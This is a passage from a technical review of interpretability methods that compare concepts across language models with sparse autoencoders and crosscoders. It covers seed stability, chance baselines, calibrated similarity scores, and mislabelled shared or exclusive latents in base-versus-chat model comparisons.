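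The same limits can also hide a shared concept. If a flat boundary separates the concept in one model but other concepts surround it in another, a ReLU SAE may find it only in the first. Hindupur and colleagues did not compare models in this way, but their results suggest repeating the comparison with a second type of SAE as a check. Even if ReLU and TopK SAEs agree, both could miss the same concept, since both rebuild activations by adding up a few fixed directions.

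### Concepts that are curves or surfaces

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. The days form a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

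An SAE can represent a curve in three ways:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents covers the whole curve, and their strengths give the position along it.
- Shattering: each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap.
- Dilution: many overlapping latents share the curve, and no small group accounts for it.

In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, capture worked best at an intermediate number of active latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama and found that the number of latents needed to rebuild each shape was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupied, which points to dilution. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others that followed the decade.

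Two models could represent the week as the same loop and still appear to differ if their SAEs divide it differently. One SAE might have a latent for each day and the other latents for the weekend, midweek and the days on either side, so few latents would match one to one.

Matching groups of latents might work better. Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of grouping latents that belong to the same shape. Grouping by the angle between decoder vectors failed, but grouping by which latents tend to be active together, or to exclude one another, recovered the sets for days, colours and temperature. They call such grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once. They also studied only single models, so using the grouping to compare models remains a proposal.

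### Same model, different seed

Curved concepts may be one reason why SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights (the seed) learn different concepts. If a curve can be divided in many equally good ways, the seed can determine which division an SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues showed a similar effect in artificial data with 80 ordinary concepts and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary concepts reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found the plane itself.

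The figure of 30% shared latents in Llama 3 8B depends on a fairly strict definition. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once with their encoder vectors and once with their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this definition, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Larger dictionaries lowered the overlap and longer training raised it.

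Some unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it predicted its activity well. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU, even with the same number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same in GPT-2. With just over 60 latents active at a time, 81% of ReLU latents recurred in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. However, the ReLU SAE explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

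Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Position*. They prove that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, up to order and scale, if reconstruction is perfect, the data are varied enough and no two permitted codes produce the same activation. On artificial data, TopK recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for a standard SAE. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, but two TopK SAEs trained on a language model still had an average similarity of 0.80. This doesn't directly contradict the 30% figure, which is a proportion of latents rather than an average similarity. If 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest 0.4, the average would also be about 0.80.

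*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) doesn't resolve this disagreement, but notes that different numbers of latents that never activate may explain part of it. The paper also shows how a study can overstate stability. Archetypal SAEs, which were designed to be more stable, began every run with the same decoder vectors, so the runs agreed before training started. With random starts, their runs agreed less than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of SAEs, has a similar problem. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it had the same seed, so a match between two of them may partly reflect their common starting point.

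### Reading an overlap against the ceiling

Because two SAEs of one model describe the same concepts, their overlap is a practical ceiling on what a researcher should expect from two different models, provided the SAEs and the matching procedure are the same. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be the proportion of one model's concepts that the other model also has, and p the probability that a latent for a given concept reappears in a second SAE of the same model. Then

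expected overlap = s × p, so s = overlap ÷ p

Suppose two models have an overlap of 30%.

| Overlap between two SAEs of one model | Concepts shared by the two models |
|---|---|
| 30%, as in Llama 3 8B | 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 100% |
| 42%, as in Pythia-160M | 0.30 ÷ 0.42 = 71% |
| 75%, as in GPT-2 | 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 40% |

The GPT-2 figure is the average rate at which latents reappeared in Gerasimov and colleagues' 96 runs, which used a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule. Without the ceiling, the same 30% could mean either that the models are as alike as two descriptions of one model or that they differ in most of their concepts.

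The calculation assumes that no latents match by chance and that shared concepts are as reproducible as the rest. Either assumption may not hold. Stable latents tend to be active more often, and models probably share the more common concepts, so shared concepts may well have a higher p. For example, an overlap of 15% and an average p of 30% imply that half the concepts are shared. But if p is 50% for the shared concepts, only 30% of concepts are shared.

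The ceiling also has to come from the same procedure as the comparison between models. Lan and colleagues typically kept 20% of pairs, but this figure can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because Lan and colleagues paired latents by correlation instead of cosine similarity. The right ceiling would come from applying their procedure to two SAEs of a single model.

*Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that makes both ReLU and TopK SAEs more stable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. More training also helps up to a point, but in their main setup about 8% of latents still reappeared in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens.

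### When one label hides a difference

Two latents that deserve the same name may still point in different directions. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on images and text for CLIP and three similar models, then found the latents that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The average cosine distance between an object's image direction and its text direction was 0.511, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Differences between training runs do not fully explain this gap, because image and text latents were further apart than latents from two SAEs trained on the same kind of input.

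A single SAE for both kinds of input can then learn one latent for the concept in images and another for it in text, if it has enough latents, so a shared concept looks like two exclusive ones. If it has too few, it merges directions that lie close together, whether or not they represent the same concept. Adding a loss can force the two into one latent, but that latent captures less of the concept. In Lee and colleagues' simplest case, the best single direction loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength, where ρ is the cosine between the image and text directions, or about a quarter at a cosine of 0.49.

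*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that images and text for the same class shared some of their most active latents in LLaVA 1.5, for most of the classes examined. LLaVA processes both kinds of input in a single language model. The paper describes its comparison of images and text as preliminary.

Automatic labels can hide a second kind of difference. A language model usually writes them after reading the passages on which a latent is most active, so they give little information about how the latent behaves elsewhere. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them changes only the script. Karne chose latents in Gemma 3 27B that had labels describing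 content and were active on both the English version of a sentence and a Russian paraphrase, then measured how often they failed to activate on other versions of the same sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a Polish skier. A more general latent may have been active instead, but Karne did not check. The selection favoured latents that work in English and Russian, which somewhat inflates the gap between Serbian and the other languages. It does not inflate the gap between the two alphabets, which was almost absent at layer 16.

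Latents labelled "political leaders" in two models could therefore activate similarly on English text but differently on Serbian text. A researcher who matched them by label would count them as the same concept.

### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes a similar view, and adds that no SAE can reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in its training data. On this view, an SAE gives researchers a set of candidate coordinates that they then have to test.

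There is good evidence that SAE latents can be useful even when another training run doesn't find the same ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data to one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents strictly matched the larger run when the SAE was trained on 5 million tokens, rising to 29% with 50 million. Yet with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only modestly worse, and single latents identified given concepts about as well.

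This reply works well for someone who wants to find or change a particular behaviour in one model, because the latent only has to work for that purpose. It works less well for comparing models because, as Song and colleagues point out, matching or combining latents from different models presupposes that the latents are stable. A count of shared concepts depends on how the SAE divided the activation space, and Ghosh and colleagues' result means that two models could appear to have little in common just because one of their SAEs was trained on less data.

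## How much agreement would appear by chance?

The overlap between two SAEs of one model is a ceiling for the overlap between different models. A comparison also needs a floor, called a null baseline, which is the score it would give if there were no learned correspondence. This floor can be well above zero and depends on which part of the comparison the researcher randomizes.

| Baseline | What the researcher makes random | What a score well above it rules out |
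|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | Which latent in one dictionary goes with which in the other | Any pairing of the same latents would have scored as well |
| Unrelated inputs | Which text's activation in one model goes with which text's in the other | The score comes from the size of the activation spaces or from a search over many layers |
| Untrained networks | The models' weights | The texts and the architecture produce the agreement without any learning |
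| Random dictionaries | The latents' directions or activation patterns | Almost any large dictionary would have done as well |

### Shuffled pairings

Lan and colleagues used the first baseline when they compared their matched latents with random pairings, which scored close to zero. That baseline is easy to beat because most random pairs join unrelated latents. For a harder version, they took groups of latents whose top tokens belonged to one category, such as emotions or countries, and shuffled the pairs only within each group, so even the random pairs joined related latents.

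Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion latents had an SVCCA score of 0.83 when matched and 0.15 on average when shuffled. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, 21 country latents scored 0.39 when matched and 0.17 on average when shuffled. About 7% of the country shuffles scored at least as high as the real match, so the country result could be due to chance. Small groups tend to have higher chance scores. For comparison, 228 time-related latents in Pythia averaged only 0.05 when shuffled.

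Shuffling leaves the trained models and their dictionaries as they were, so it cannot show whether learning produced a match.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in some of these they also replaced the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). A control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so no word had a stable representation.

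They then measured how interpretable the latents were by testing an automatically generated description of each one. A language model received passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the latent had been active on those tokens. A score of 1 is perfect, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored near 0.5. Standard measures of reconstruction were often similar for both versions. The gap in scores was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M, which fits an earlier finding that these scores distinguish trained from untrained one-layer transformers.

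Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that language is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties of the text and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change but z does not, so an SAE could recover z from an untrained network. The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could represent the outputs more sparsely than the inputs at the same reconstruction quality. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more.

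Token entropy did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. It is low if a latent is active on only one or a few distinct tokens, and high if its activity is spread over many. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the randomised models. High entropy alone does not show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the control's latents also scored high and were uninterpretable.

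If the tide latent is active only on the word "tide", a match between two models is weak evidence of learning, because such a latent needs no training and would probably appear in two untrained models with the same tokenizer. A match would be much better evidence of learning if the latent were also active on passages about tides that never use the word.

Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights (apart from the embeddings), using the same 100 million tokens, and compared the two sets of latents directly. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between corresponding layers, and only about 1% of pairs passed their filters. They take this as evidence that their method picks up structure the model has learned.

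That is reasonable, but comparing with the usual 20% of pairs makes the contrast look stronger than it is. SAEs trained on so little text did poorly in general, and comparisons that used them kept only 2% to 4% of pairs on average. Two such SAEs of the trained model that differed only in their seeds had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 on corresponding layers.

The experiment also compares a trained model with a random one and finds that their latents differ. It does not measure how similar the latents of two untrained models would be, which is the baseline that any claimed similarity between two trained models has to exceed. Measuring that baseline would require training SAEs on two networks with independent random weights and matching their latents by the same procedure.

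### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They tested three baselines on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder vector can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
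- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, which largely fixes the inputs that activate each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several standard tests. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

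Most of the best results came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is a fairly generous baseline. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets a vector turn about 37 degrees from where it started. A vector that starts at right angles to a concept's direction can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. The fully frozen versions did worse on some tests. Their reconstructions explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and they scored about 0.6 on editing facts. In one comparison, however, the frozen decoder matched a trained SAE at identifying concepts, with both scoring 0.70.

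Korznikov and colleagues suggest that size alone can raise this last score, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by luck. The same applies to matching latents between models.

SAEs have also been tested on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types tested explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three types recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. If SAEs of real models behave similarly, a comparison between models will mostly cover common concepts and miss many of the rare ones.

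Korznikov and colleagues did not run their baselines on crosscoders or use them to compare models. To compare two models this way, one could train a frozen-decoder SAE on each, match the latents as usual and count the matched pairs. The two SAEs should start from different random vectors, because Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder vectors stay near their starting values even in ordinary training.

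### Two scores for whole activation spaces

Studies of the Platonic hypothesis usually compare activations directly, without an SAE. One common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row for each of n texts and one column for each number in model A's activations, and let Y be the same for model B. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

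where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It is high when texts that are similar to each other in A, as measured by the inner product of their activations, are also similar in B. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves it unchanged.

The other score is the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues used, known as mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN):

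mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

Here Nₓ(i) is the set of k texts closest to text i in model A, and Nᵧ(i) is the same for model B. If k is 5 and the two sets share two texts, text i contributes 0.4 to the average.

The scores have very different chance levels. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected neighbour overlap between unrelated activations is k/(n − 1), however wide the models are. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 texts, that is about 0.01. The chance level of CKA rises with width, because every column of X has a small accidental correlation with every column of Y, and wider models have more columns. If X and Y are independent random noise with d columns each, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.84 for 4,096 columns and 800 texts. The activations of real models vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so their chance level of CKA is usually lower.

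### Are untrained models more alike than trained ones?

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 problems from four benchmarks, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. The average CKA between models was 0.864 for untrained versions and 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbour overlap (k = 5) was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that a common architecture makes models similar from the start and that training makes them less similar.

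Width could account for much of the CKA result. All 14 models have well over 800 numbers per activation, and the untrained score is close to what pure noise would give in a model with 4,096. But width can't explain the neighbour overlap. Chance alone would give an overlap of only about 0.006 (5/799), so the untrained models do agree on which problems are close to one another.

Architecture is one possible reason that random networks agree, but the networks are also given the same problems, which differ in length, format and wording. A random network preserves many of these differences, so two random networks may group the problems in similar ways. Repeating the test on problems of similar length and format would show how much of the agreement comes from those two differences.

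The trained models' similarity also varied widely between layers, which the average doesn't show. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict whether its answer would be correct. The trained models' CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and reached 0.944 in the middle layers. So over much of their depth, trained models were at least as similar as the untrained average. Training seems to separate models mainly in the later layers, where they turn the processed input into an answer.

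Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 between embedding layers, and infer that the similarity in later layers comes from learned transformations. That inference is hard to reconcile with the high scores of models that had learned nothing. The CKA may be zero because every prompt ended in the same token, which would make the embedding at that position identical for every problem and leave no variation to compare.

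Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one doesn't isolate the agreement that comes from training. For example, two untrained models might both group problems by length, while two trained models group them by subject. The trained pair could then score lower and still share something the untrained pair lacks. A more direct test would compare trained models with untrained ones. If two trained models agree with each other much more than either agrees with an untrained model, the shared inputs and architecture are unlikely to explain the difference.

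### Calibrating a score

Gröger and colleagues correct for width by measuring the chance level of each comparison. They keep model A's activations in order and shuffle model B's, so that A's activation on one text goes with B's activation on another. They then recompute the score and repeat this at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the score that unrelated activations would exceed at most 5% of the time. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores, counting the real one. The calibrated score is

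max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A calibrated score of 0 means the real score did not exceed the threshold, and a perfect match still scores 1.

Suppose two wide models have a CKA of 0.86 and a threshold of 0.80, which gives a calibrated score of (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30. Two narrower models have a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50. The narrower pair has more agreement beyond chance, even though its raw score is lower.

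Searching for the best pair of layers can also inflate agreement. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to compare, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Deeper models can therefore seem more similar just because there are more pairs to choose from. They also tend to be wider, which raises the score of each pair.

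To correct for this, the researcher repeats the search over layers on shuffled texts. For each shuffle, the researcher reorders the texts in the same way for every layer of model B, recomputes the score for every pair of layers and keeps the highest. If this raised the threshold for the wide models from 0.80 to 0.83, their calibrated score would fall from 0.30 to (0.86 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 0.18. In simulations with pure noise, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores.

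### From Plato to Aristotle

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, following the procedure Huh and colleagues had used to support the Platonic hypothesis. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity rose with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
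| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap hardly changed. The trend in CKA became much weaker, though at least one version of CKA still showed a moderate correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs remained more similar than expected by chance on both kinds of measure. The models therefore share some large-scale structure, but there is little evidence that they share more of it as they become more capable.

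The agreement that does grow is about which items are close together, not how far apart they are. A version of CKA that gives most weight to distances between nearby items showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two spaces with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but not vice versa. Comparisons between language and video models showed a similar pattern, where neighbour overlap rose with capability only for the larger video models.

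Calibrating by shuffling assumes that the items are interchangeable. Neighbouring tokens in a passage are not, so a study that correlates latents over tokens should shuffle whole passages. Usama and Chang's problems come from four benchmarks. Shuffling only within each benchmark would show whether the models agree on anything beyond which benchmark a problem comes from.

Calibration also doesn't show that an agreement was learned. The neighbour overlap of 0.592 between untrained models is so far above 0.006 that calibration would almost certainly not remove it. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks given the same inputs had a calibrated CKA of zero, but those inputs were random numbers without the structure of real text. A claim that two models learned the same thing therefore needs an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one.

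### What a failed baseline shows

When a score fails to distinguish a trained model from a random one, defenders of SAEs can reply that this discredits the score but does not show that the models share nothing or that their latents are meaningless. The critics largely agree. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call their results "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

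The reply is sound, and the differences in token entropy support it. But untrained models can also produce latents with high interpretability scores, so finding such a latent in each of two models is still not enough to show that they share a concept.

Applying the baseline to particular kinds of latent could give better evidence than applying it to the total. Suppose a matching procedure finds 1,000 pairs of latents between two trained models and 600 between two untrained ones. Judging by these totals alone, the texts and the architecture could account for most of the matches. But if 550 of the trained pairs and 590 of the untrained pairs are active on only a single word, then 450 trained pairs have a wider range, compared with 10 untrained pairs.

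## When does a joint dictionary call a concept shared or exclusive by mistake?

Researchers label a crosscoder's latents as shared or exclusive by comparing the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors for each latent. Training can shrink one model's vector to almost zero even when that model represents the concept, which produces a false exclusive. False sharing happens when one latent represents different concepts in the two models. A comparison can beat every chance baseline and still get these labels wrong. Changes to the crosscoder that reduce one error tend to increase the other.

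### Complete shrinkage

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied base models and the chat models fine-tuned from them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, they describe two ways the original crosscoder, often called the L1 crosscoder after its sparsity penalty, makes shared concepts look exclusive to one model.

That penalty can cause complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent's activation is fixed at 1 and the concept has strength s in one of the models. If the decoder vector points the right way and has length d, the part of the loss that concerns this model is

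(s − d)² + λd

This is lowest at d = s − λ/2, or at d = 0 if s is smaller than λ/2.

If a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, a penalty λ of 0.8 shortens each decoder vector by λ/2 = 0.4. The chat vector ends up with length 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the base vector with length 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The crosscoder therefore labels the concept exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also represents it. Keeping the correct length of 0.4 in the base model would remove a squared error of 0.16 but add a penalty of 0.32.

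The cut-off depends on the concept's strength in each model, not on the ratio of the two strengths. With strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, the lengths would be 0.1 and 0, so a concept that is almost equally strong in both models can look exclusive.

### Latent decoupling

The other cause of false exclusives is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into one latent per model. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, each on 80 passages, and they share 60 of those passages. An accurate description would have a shared latent for the 60 common passages and an exclusive latent for each model's other 20. But the crosscoder can reconstruct the activations equally well with two exclusive latents, each active on all 80 of its model's passages.

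| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty, if all lengths and strengths are 1 | (60 × 2) + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Number of times a latent is active | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Places used in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

The L1 penalty is the same either way, and the two-latent solution leaves a latent free to represent something else. Both latents then look exclusive, even though the base model also represents refusal on three quarters of the passages where the chat latent is active.

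Minder and colleagues found signs of this in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found 109 pairs in which a latent exclusive to the chat model had nearly the same direction as one exclusive to the base model (cosine above 0.9). Some pairs were often active together, as decoupling predicts, but in about 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. The models may represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts. That would be a real difference between the models, but it wouldn't mean that either one lacks the concept.

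Decoupling might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had earlier found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model when they compared versions of Claude, and why the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. In a simulation, concepts that both models had but rarely activated together appeared as exclusive latents for both models. But the counts were uneven in the Gemma crosscoder, which had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model and 1,437 exclusive to the base model.

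### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues' test for false exclusives, latent scaling, checks whether a latent labelled "chat-only" also helps to explain the base model's activations. Let xᴬ be the base activation, xᴮ the chat activation, c the latent's strength and fᴮ its chat decoder vector. The test finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖βcfᴮ − xᴬ‖²

over many tokens, then does the same with xᴮ in place of xᴬ. Dividing the base multiplier by the chat multiplier gives a ratio near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The division matters because directions overlap under superposition, so even a truly exclusive latent can have a base multiplier slightly above zero.

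Two further ratios show what went wrong:

- The error ratio replaces each activation with the part that the other latents fail to reconstruct. It is high after complete shrinkage, because the concept is still in the base activation but no latent accounts for it.
- The reconstruction ratio replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. It is high after latent decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model.

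In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.4/1 = 0.4 and the reconstruction ratio is 0, so the test recovers the true ratio of strengths. In the refusal example, the error ratio is 0 and the reconstruction ratio is 60/80 = 0.75, if shrinkage is ignored. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the latents in both examples would be rejected.

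### What BatchTopK changes

Minder and colleagues also trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. This rule scores each latent by its activation multiplied by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors, then keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs. The number of active latents can vary between inputs but averages k.

BatchTopK does not penalise length, so it removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling because it limits how many latents are active. In the refusal example, the accurate description uses 100 activations and the decoupled one uses 160. But the accurate description needs one more latent, so a small dictionary may still favour decoupling.

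The two Gemma crosscoders each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time. Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector. They then used latent scaling with a threshold of 0.6 to count false exclusives. They repeated the comparison on other pairs of models.

| Models compared | L1: latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | BatchTopK: false |
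|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat and medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | None to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | None to test |

The number of Gemma's 3,176 chat-only latents that pass depends on the threshold. When both ratios must be below 0.6, 982 pass. Only 201 pass at 0.4, and 13 at 0.2.

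BatchTopK's labels are much more reliable, but they miss many exclusive latents. In its Gemma crosscoder, 979 latents had both ratios below 0.4, yet only 134 met the decoder-length cut-off for chat-only. In the medical comparison, 55 latents had both ratios below 0.4 and none met the cut-off, so a researcher who looked only at decoder lengths would have concluded that medical training added nothing.

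Part of the reason is that BatchTopK, like a small dictionary, favours shared latents. It picks a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in only one. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase.

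BatchTopK may also cause some false sharing. It labelled 62,373 latents as shared, and L1 labelled 53,569. But the two models' decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for only 61% of BatchTopK's shared latents, compared with 90% of L1's. Cosine similarity is a reasonable check here because the chat model started as a copy of the base model. A low value could mean that one latent covers different concepts, or that the models use the same concept differently, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest.

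### Do the exclusive latents affect behaviour?

If a latent captures something specific to the chat model, adding that latent to the base model's activations should make them work more like the chat model's. Minder and colleagues did this with groups of latents and passed the results through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones using KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

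In each crosscoder, 3,176 latents were ranked by how exclusive their decoder lengths made them look, and the top half was compared with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50%, and the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced it no more than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a group that reduced the divergence almost as much as the best BatchTopK group.

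In both crosscoders, adding all the latents reduced the divergence by about 78% near the start of a response and about 59% over the whole response. So the two crosscoders had captured similar information about how the models differ, and the L1 labels were the main problem. Both also missed a lot. Over whole responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct did slightly more to restore the chat model's predictions than the latents did. A list of exclusive latents would therefore leave out some of the differences between the models even if every label were correct.

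BatchTopK's chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret. Some responded to requests for harmful instructions, others to false statements by the user or to requests that lacked necessary information. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. When Minder and colleagues steered the chat model by adding a refusal latent's decoder vector to its activations, the model began its answer by refusing to explain how to make cheese. But the crosscoder cannot show whether fine-tuning created such a concept or only changed when an existing one is active.

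### False sharing between architectures

False sharing is a greater concern when neither model descends from the other. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same scientific papers, code and stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their decoder vectors in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates how much such models share.

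The cosines are weak evidence for that, though it may be right. If you copied a model, rotated its activation space at random and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the copy would compute the same thing as the original. Yet the two models' directions for any concept would usually have a cosine near zero, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. Two models trained from separate random starts also have no common coordinates, so their decoder vectors can be unrelated even for a concept they share.

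A joint dictionary could still mistake two different concepts for one shared concept. Suppose one model represents French text and the other represents accented letters. The two often occur in the same passages, so a single latent could reconstruct both fairly well, with a decoder vector for French in one model and for accents in the other. When the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, this can reduce the loss more than giving each concept its own latent.

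A researcher could detect this by computing each model's contribution to the latent's activation separately, which is possible because the encoder adds the two, and checking whether they rise and fall on the same passages. On Spanish text with many accents, the contribution for accents should be higher than the one for French. Chaudhari and colleagues did not run this test.

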